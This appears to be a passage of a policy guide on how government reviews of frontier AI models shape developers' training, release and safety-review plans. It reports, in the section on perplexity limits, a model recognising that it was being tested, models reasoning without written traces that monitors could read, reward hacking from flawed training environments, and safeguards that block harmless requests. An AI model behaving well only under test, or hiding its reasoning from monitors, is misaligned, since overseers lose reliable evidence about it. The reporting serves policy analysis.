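Uncertainty about how long a review will take costs money even when the average review is short. If every review took exactly 23.4 days, the developer in the example would still lose $187 million, but it could announce the right date every time. When the length is uncertain, even its best choice of date, day 30, adds a cost equal to 18.6 idle days, or another $149 million at $8 million a day.

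The lack of a deadline makes this worse because a review then has no maximum length to plan for. If two in every hundred reviews took 180 days instead of 14, the mean would rise by only 3.3 days, but the expected loss would grow by about $27 million.

A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell how much preparation is enough. It may fail and need a second review, or add safeguards that nobody required and that block harmless requests. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the executive order does not state what the 30 days are for. Press reports suggested that officials would use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities before release. If so, the review might last as long as it takes hospitals and banks to repair their software, and a developer could do little to speed that up.

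Some companies seem willing to accept stricter rules if they are predictable. In late June, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the proposed vetting system had left some in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation. The report came during the most confused weeks of the year, so the feeling may have faded once companies saw the August framework.

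### Customers, investors and idle chips

Most businesses that use frontier models wait for a new one at the same time, so a delay alone doesn't put them behind their competitors. Fenwick identifies two exceptions. A business can fall behind if a competitor gets early access as a trusted partner. A business that needs a fix in the new model may also have to live with a known flaw for another month, and a small company may have to take engineers off other work to build a workaround. Fenwick advises businesses not to promise customers anything that depends on having a new model the day it is released, and to design their systems so that they can switch to another model.

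The effect on investors is harder to measure. Anthropic's chief executive called the company's own delays "costly", but Johnson's report gives no figure, so investors cannot tell how much revenue was lost and how much was only postponed.

Idle computing capacity is probably a smaller cost than lost sales. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has reserved 20,000 chips for a launch at $2 an hour each. Leaving them all unused would cost just under $1 million a day, compared with the $8 million a day in lost margin. The developer could also use them to run its older models or the experiments that take up most of its research computing.

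Delaying internal use can set a developer back more than delaying public release. Anthropic postponed the public release of its latest model and also limited its own employees' use of it. If a model would help staff write code and run experiments, holding it back also slows work on later models.

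## How does an expected review change the planning of a training run?

A developer decides the size of a training run before officials have a model to test. If a rule depends on training compute, the developer can calculate then whether it will apply. Under the US federal order's capability test, the developer can only estimate the chance that officials will want to review the model.

### From a plan to a compute figure

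Developers start planning a large training run by training a series of small models. *Scaling Laws*, an online chapter, explains that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink smoothly as its developer adds parameters (the learned numbers in the model), training text and compute. Developers can therefore fit a curve to the small models' results and predict the results of a much larger run.

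Once the team has chosen a size, a standard formula gives the approximate compute:

*C* = 6*ND*

*C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For every token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which takes 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models *N* counts only the parameters in use.

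Suppose a developer plans a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and 4 × 10^13 tokens (40 trillion):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A planned pre-training run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP is almost ten times the EU threshold of 10^25, so the developer knows from the plan alone that it must notify the European Commission. The run is also 4% below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. If the developer adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good results, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26. California counts later training, so the finished model exceeds the state's threshold even though pre-training alone did not.

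A team this close to a threshold has to set its post-training budget before it can answer the legal question. It also has little room to change its plans. Even without the reinforcement learning, training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would use up the 4% margin, and that would add less than four days to a three-month run.

The developer's simplest option is to assume the law will cover the model and start on the documents early. It could instead drop just over 1% of its training data, which would bring the training compute back under 10^26 operations. The model would be almost exactly as capable and dangerous as the one planned.

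### Do developers stop just short of the threshold?

If many developers trimmed their training runs to stay below 10^26 operations, recent models would cluster just below that threshold, with a gap just above it. There is no public evidence of such a pattern, but the data are too incomplete to rule it out. Our World in Data, a research publisher, reports that Epoch AI has no compute figure for about half of the models it considers notable, including many of the newest leading models.

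Outside estimates can also be far off. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Anthropic released new information in December, Nesov considered what would follow if the true figure was four times lower. Errors that large would hide any cluster in the estimates.

The largest models show no sign of being kept small to stay under the state compute threshold. Epoch's highest training compute estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than nine times that threshold. Developers also have commercial reasons to train smaller models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch found that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believes OpenAI was dismayed that its big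 model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

Developers gain little by keeping a training run under 10^26 operations, because the state laws mostly require documents that leading developers already publish, and the federal review does not depend on compute.

### Why compute predicts less than it used to

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. The fullest account of the disclosure is 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which is in Chinese.

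The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The statement therefore does not show whether Fable 5 was above or below the state threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low figures to better algorithms. Suppose each year's improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third. If a model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train in the first year, an equally capable model would take 10^26 in the second and about 3.3 × 10^25 in the third. By the second year, training a model with the same abilities would no longer exceed the state threshold.

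Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes to work such as experiments, which isn't included in a count of the compute used to train one model.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. This tenfold cut would bring many more models under the law, but if efficiency kept tripling every year, it would offset only about two years of progress.

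A capability test avoids this problem because it measures what the model can do, however little compute the developer used. But it makes planning harder because the developer gets the result only after paying for the training. Testing smaller models of the same design and snapshots from partway through the run can give some warning, though post-training may still add skills. Even if the developer sees only a 70% chance that the federal order will cover its model, it may have to reserve the full 30 days in its schedule, because it can't easily make room for them later.

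### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using perplexity to compare models from different developers and to inform shared safety standards. Developers can forecast a model's perplexity before training and check it during the run. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would limit themselves, but a regulator could use the same measure to trigger a review.

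Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen before. To calculate it, testers look up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms over all *n* tokens, which gives the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, *L*. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better.

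| Trigger | When the developer knows the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Better algorithms need less compute for the same ability |
| Perplexity | Forecast before training, measured during it | It misses what reinforcement learning adds |
| Capability tests | After training, with some warning from snapshots | The result comes too late to change the size of the run |

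Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, or equivalently better compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on part of its own code and published the scores. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

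Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.70 to 0.68, but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Such a limit could affect OpenAI's plans soon. An internal model from November had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

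That projection is rough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change of pace comes from how OpenAI measured it, although Mowshowitz doubts this.

### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan replied twelve days after Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an "excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

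Loss measures the model after pre-training, so it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. The figures for four older OpenAI models show this. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

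A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the stronger model. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This is a good reason not to rely on perplexity alone, though Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse than it should to stay within a limit. For example, it could change how training winds down or train the model partly on a different objective. Neither change would necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for a low loss. To lower its capability score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and auditors could catch a lie more easily than a manipulated loss.

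The last objection is that a limit on pre-training could push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards. If one rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can strengthen that behaviour. Kaplan supports the objection with an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, where lower scores mean less misbehaviour. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

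Four models from one company are weak evidence that larger base models are safer. Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well. OpenAI has evidence that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which is a risk because it leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the AI systems doing the monitoring will improve too.

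A more practical problem is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. The model that treats the word as one token has a loss per token of 1.2, while the model that splits it into two averages 0.6 and appears much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but developers would still need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI's test text comes from its own code, so other developers cannot simply repeat the measurement.

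According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

### When an updated model counts as a new one

Developers often keep training a model after its release, so they also need to know when an update brings new duties. In the EU, that depends on whether the developer has started a new large pre-training run. In California, it depends on whether the model is "substantially modified", but the law sets no figure for how much change is substantial.

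Suppose the developer releases the planned model in March with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and very little post-training, then adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning for a new version in June. In the EU, the June version is an update of the same model and needs no new notification. In California, it is the first version to exceed 10^26 FLOP, so the developer must publish a transparency report when deploying it.

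Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than most customers would use to adapt a model.

A version number doesn't reliably show whether a model counts as new in the EU. Anthropic's loss was 0.250 for Fable 5, 0.248 for Fable 5.1 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Since loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the drop suggests that the base model changed. In backslashN's thread, Nesov guesses that Anthropic made Fable 5.2 by giving Fable 5 more pre-training. If so, the two would probably count as one model in the EU. If Anthropic had instead started a new large pre-training run, Fable 5.2 would be a new model with its own notification, even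 though the product name would be the same.

When a rule uses a capability threshold, the amount of extra training matters less than its effect. A small update could push a model past the threshold if it improved the skill that officials test, so a developer has to repeat the relevant tests after any training that might improve that skill.

### Anthropic's delay before training

No US federal rule requires a developer to wait before starting a training run, but Anthropic chose to do so. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to pre-training of the company's next generation of models, which moved pre-training from November to January.

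Anthropic delayed training its latest model mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It makes sense to do the security work before training, because a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

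*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following a law that Amodei would like Congress to pass. Amodei called a six-week wait "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company may recover part of that time, since methods keep improving while it waits. If efficiency triples every year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 13% more out of the same compute.

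Anthropic announced two other holds in the same essay, and they apply at different stages.

| Measure | What it holds up | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before training | Pre-training of the next generation of models | From November to January, possibly longer |
| Wait after training | Use of a new frontier model in research to improve later models | 14 days |
| Pause in launches | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic's classifiers for detecting misuse improve |

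Some reports confuse the training delay with the paused launches. The subheading of Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the next model as waiting until January, which sounds like a release date, although the article describes the delay correctly. Johnson's headline about a six-week delay for Anthropic's "latest frontier model" could also suggest that it was holding back a finished product.

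Pre-training will start in January at the earliest. If it took three months, it would end no earlier than April, with post-training and testing still to come. The six weeks are therefore not time that a finished model spent waiting for release. The pause in launches, which has no fixed length, did hold back finished models and delay some releases.

#### The 14-day wait

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. The company can use that time to evaluate the model's safety and abilities. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and said it might get longer.

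The wait matters because Anthropic's models already greatly speed up its research. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers believed AI was responsible for much of the increase.

The two-week wait should delay research by much less than two weeks, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, 14 days without it would delay the company's research by a little over two days. The wait is much longer than the 24-hour check on Mythos Preview, but it delays only one kind of internal use.

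Anthropic could shorten or drop any of these holds without asking a government. That could change in California, where a state report published on 18 November recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. The report also recommends giving the state power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not law, but if the legislature adopted them, developers would have to schedule outside checks during training as well as before release.

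## How does an expected review change products and release plans?

After training a model, a developer still has to decide which version to sell, to whom and when. In 2026 US officials objected to particular uses, mainly hacking, and to particular users. A developer that expects a review can restrict those uses and users and try to keep the rest of its launch plan.

| Choice | What the developer gains | What it gives up |
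|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | Experience of real use, with few people able to misuse the model | Most early sales |
| Separate version for vetted security users | Defenders get the model's full abilities | Staff time for vetting, and useful work by people who never apply |
| Safeguards that block some uses | A public launch | Harmless requests that the safeguards block by mistake |
| Access limited by country or nationality | Sales can start elsewhere | Customers in the excluded group |
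| Smaller, more frequent updates | Improvements reach customers sooner | Time spent on more reviews |
| Internal use only | Help with research and no release review | All sales of the model |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026, two months before the executive order, to give Mythos Preview to organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so it was postponing sales and also paying for much of the early use.

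The preview gave defenders a head start, which helps only if they can fix the flaws they find. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and fixing them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months, so holding back its model would protect defenders only temporarily.

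On 2 June Anthropic announced that it planned to add about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new organisations came from more than 15 countries, including India, France and Japan, according to The Free Press Journal. Many worked in power, water or healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The US export order interrupted the expansion ten days later.

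Anthropic started this staged release on its own, but by June it was consulting the government about the expansion. Trump signed the executive order on the day Anthropic announced the expansion. The order gives officials a role in choosing early partners but no criteria for the choice, according to A&O Shearman's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). A developer planning a preview today cannot be sure that officials will leave its list of customers unchanged.

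### The public version

Anthropic's position on a public release changed within a week. On 2 June it wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and said the safeguards were robust enough. It may have finished building them by then, but it also accepted safeguards that blocked more than it wanted.

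Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company tuned its classifiers cautiously so that it could launch safely and quickly. The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

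This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but far more often for some customers than for others. At launch, Opus 4.8 handled most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biology lab that chose Fable 5 got little benefit from Fable 5 in its main work. The safeguards had much less effect on other work. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on one set of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to the safeguards.

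With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. A business that had promised clients that no AI supplier would store their data could not use either model without breaking that promise. By November, Anthropic was preparing a system that would store and check the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

Selling two versions did not guarantee a smoother review, since the June export order covered both.

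### Daybreak

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work, was from the start easier to join than Glasswing. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as more open but still carefully gated. In June OpenAI expanded Daybreak while Anthropic's two models were off the market, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* noted. ITPro reported that security companies could now use GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions in their own products. A hospital could benefit through its security supplier without joining the programme.

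In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers its general models without the outer filters that screen requests about cybersecurity. Daybreak Red offers models with special training for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login:

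| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters barely changed how Sol responded to these requests, because it is also trained to refuse them. OpenAI therefore had to train a separate model for professionals who test systems by attacking them. That model did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI thinks is probably because its reports were sometimes too short. OpenAI also had to assess the model separately under its safety framework, and rated it below the Critical level.

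Anthropic chose the first Glasswing members, whereas both individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI checks their identities, monitors their use and requires legal attestations. From September it also required individual users to have hardware security keys. Anthropic has since moved closer to this approach. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

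### Smaller and more frequent updates

Suppose improvements become ready at a steady rate, the developer sends a new version for review every *T* days, and each review takes *r* days. On average, an improvement reaches customers after:

*T* / 2 + *r*

With 30-day reviews, a developer that submits a version every 180 days makes customers wait an average of 120 days for each improvement. Submitting every 60 days cuts the average wait to 60 days but requires six reviews a year instead of two. Submitting more often than that has diminishing returns, since the wait can't fall below the 30-day review.

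A small update should need less testing, but a minor version update can bring a large gain in ability. Mythos 5.2 came out 69 days after Mythos 5.1 and scored 76.3% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7%. An agency that exempted minor version updates from review would have missed that increase.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

A developer can also keep a finished model for its own staff, which avoids a release review. The model can still help with the developer's research, although internal use has its own risks.

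In autumn 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches. Amodei wrote that the company's classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson reported. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The pause did not affect models already on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as still available. Amodei did not name the delayed models or say when the pause began. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before the announcement on 30 November. It may have been one of the delayed launches, or the pause may have started after its release.

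Amodei described the pause as the company's own decision, and investors did not seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause, especially because the same essay also announced the training delay and proposed new laws.

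Anthropic probably found the pause easier because it had a strong new model on sale. In September, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to look careful without slowing down so much that customers would leave for a more capable rival. Anthropic's risk of losing customers this way grows the longer the pause lasts.

### Products that arrive late in one region

A product team can block customers in a country fairly easily by checking their location and billing address. Nationality is much harder to check, so Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in June, even though the order barred only foreigners.

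Companies often blame regulation when they release a product late in one region. In three of the four cases below, the rule did not require an official to approve the product.

| Product and region | What the company said | What the rule required | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, EU | It would expand in line with local regulations | An assessment before any high-risk use of personal data | July 2023, 16 weeks after the United States |
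| Meta AI assistant, EU | The Irish regulator had asked it to delay training on users' posts | A legal basis for using the posts | March 2025, about 18 months after the United States |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, EU | EU competition rules could force it to weaken privacy and security | Letting rivals' products work with the iPhone | March 2025, five months after the United States |
| Apple Intelligence, mainland China | It had to understand the requirements before setting a date | Official acceptance of a filing before public launch | Not launched by the start of 2026 |

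In June 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google under EU privacy law, said Google had not yet given it an assessment of the chatbot Bard. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later with more controls for users. The law requires a company to consult the regulator in advance only if the company's assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, has remained available in the EU since.

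After a regulator's request affected its training on EU users' data, Meta chose to postpone its whole assistant in Europe in June 2024. It said that without local data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. But the version it launched there in March 2025 used a model that had not been trained on EU users' data. Meta started training on public posts from EU adults that May, after giving them a chance to object.

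**Apple in the EU.** Apple blamed the delay of its AI features on iPhones in the EU on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open certain features to competitors. The EU had applied the Act to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's, and Apple offered the AI features on Macs in the EU from October 2024. That supports Apple's claim that the Act was the reason, but it does not show that the Act required a delay, and Apple later launched the features on iPhones with the Act still in force. At the start of 2026, iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, was still unavailable in the EU. Apple had given the same reason for holding it back.

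Apple needed official consent in China, where it arranged to work with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company with its own AI models. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that their application had stalled at the internet regulator amid trade tensions with the United States. If those tensions caused the delay, a better model or a more complete application might not have helped.

In 2026, the developer's home government also began to cause regional gaps in access, as Glasswing's foreign members found in June. A European power company could meet every European rule and still not get Mythos 5, because US officials had not cleared it.

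### Open-weight models

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handled both images and text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. In September it published the weights of two such models under a licence that gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The AI Act's duties for such models did not yet apply. A European company that used the models could face legal trouble, though the licence could not prevent anyone from copying the files.

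Most of the choices described above depend on the developer's control of its servers. The classifiers on Fable 5, for example, are separate systems that Anthropic runs alongside the model. If Anthropic published the model's weights, users could run it without the classifiers and would have something very close to Mythos 5. They could also train it further to remove any remaining refusals.

A review of an open-weight model has to come before publication and test what others could turn the model into. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests. OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that even this version did not reach the High level in its safety framework.

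A developer can stage an open-weight release by selling access through its own servers before it publishes the weights, which gives it time to find problems while it can still fix them. It can also publish smaller models before larger ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, taking nine months to reach the full version. Neither method helps if testers discover a danger after the final weights are public. Under the reported US exemption for open-weight models, the developer decides when to publish and how much to test first.

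### What business customers do

Many businesses plan their own products around a developer's release schedule. Forrester, a research firm, prepared advice for clients on discussing Anthropic's June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with their boards (*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, 2026). Three days after the launch, both models were no longer available.

Fenwick advises companies to find out which frontier models their products depend on and to try to join a developer's early-access programme. It also suggests that they check their customer contracts, particularly in regulated industries and government, where voluntary federal standards could become purchasing conditions.

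A contract with the developer cannot prevent a withdrawal, but it can settle who bears the losses. A promise of 30 days' notice is of little use if the government gives the developer none, as happened with Fable 5. A careful customer would ask for a refund of prepaid usage, continued access to an older model, and the right to leave if the developer doesn't restore the service by a set date. It would also want its own clients to accept late delivery caused by a government order. The same terms should apply if a new safeguard blocks the customer's main use, even if the model remains on sale.

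An older model from the same developer is often the quickest replacement. The June order did not name Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 customers could go back to it.

A second supplier helps if the first has a problem of its own, but it helps less if one government action affects both, as the US restrictions of June 2026 affected Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two suppliers has a 4% chance of a withdrawal in a given year. If withdrawals are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.16%. If half of one supplier's withdrawals coincide with a withdrawal at the other, the chance is 2%, more than twelve times as high.

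A customer worried about this could keep an open-weight model on its own hardware as a last resort. That model may be weaker and the hardware costs money, but no developer can switch the model off remotely.

A backup model needs regular use because instructions written for one model may work badly with another, and the two may handle tools or long documents differently. A company can send a small share of its real tasks to the backup each week and compare the results, so that if its main model is withdrawn, it already knows which jobs the backup can do.

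## How do developers organise risk review for an outside judge?

A developer's own staff judge a model before officials do. The company's safety framework specifies which dangers to test for, which results require stronger safeguards, and who makes the final decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks for use inside the company, where an executive who doubts a result can ask the person who ran the test. Officials who may delay a launch need evidence they can check themselves.

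### Who decides inside the company

Companies rewrite these frameworks often, so any description needs a date.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test a model and report on its capabilities. If the model reaches the High level, they also report on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior safety staff, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee then decides whether to launch the model. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a board safety committee could halt a release even if the framework allowed it.

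The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Version 3, from February 2026, moved much of the analysis into risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Outsiders review some of these reports.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Once a model reaches one of these levels, staff must write a safety case, and an internal review body must find it adequate before general release.

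| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (2024–2025 versions) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company staff, with some outside testers | Company staff, with some outside testers | Company staff, with some outside testers |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the capability report | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or an appointee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal review body |
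| What the board does | Can review and reverse the decision | Receives the decision and evidence before launch | No decision assigned to it |

OpenAI's safety advisers cannot stop a launch themselves if the chief executive disagrees with them. They depend on the board to step in, and the board can do so only if it hears about the disagreement in time.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document on how companies should check their own work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

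1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal check.** A team inside the company confirms that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
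4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) instead describes the second layer as a dedicated team that manages the controls. Such a team would be checking its own work. Deutscher also notes that the companies already followed several of these practices.

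The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Board oversight could still change how companies decide on launches, because directors would hear from the outside auditor as well as from the executives who want to launch.

### What changes when officials also judge

#### Tests that others can repeat

A company's test result is of little use to officials unless they can reproduce it. To do that, they need the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, the tools it could use, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

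The number of attempts alone can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts. A company that tries once will usually record a failure. Officials who try 20 times have a 64% chance of seeing at least one success:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Chance also affects the overall score. If a model's true success rate is 20%, two teams that each give it 100 different tasks of the same difficulty can get scores 10 percentage points apart. A developer close to a threshold should therefore report a range and agree with officials in advance how they will treat a range that includes the threshold.

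According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, warned that a weaker model with better software around it could outperform a stronger one. She added that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, which most developers guard closely.

#### Evidence that is ready sooner

A developer that only publishes a system card can finish writing it on launch day. But if officials examine the model for 30 days before partners get it, they need the main evidence when the 30 days begin. The developer has to write up its tests while post-training continues, then tell officials what has changed.

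Officials may also question a developer's reasoning, as outside reviewers already do. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how useful its models were. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and broad questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk.

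To make outside review possible, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The original report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, so a reader without this access could not have checked it properly. A developer expecting a government review can save time by having someone from another team write the hard questions first.

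#### Secure access and cleared staff

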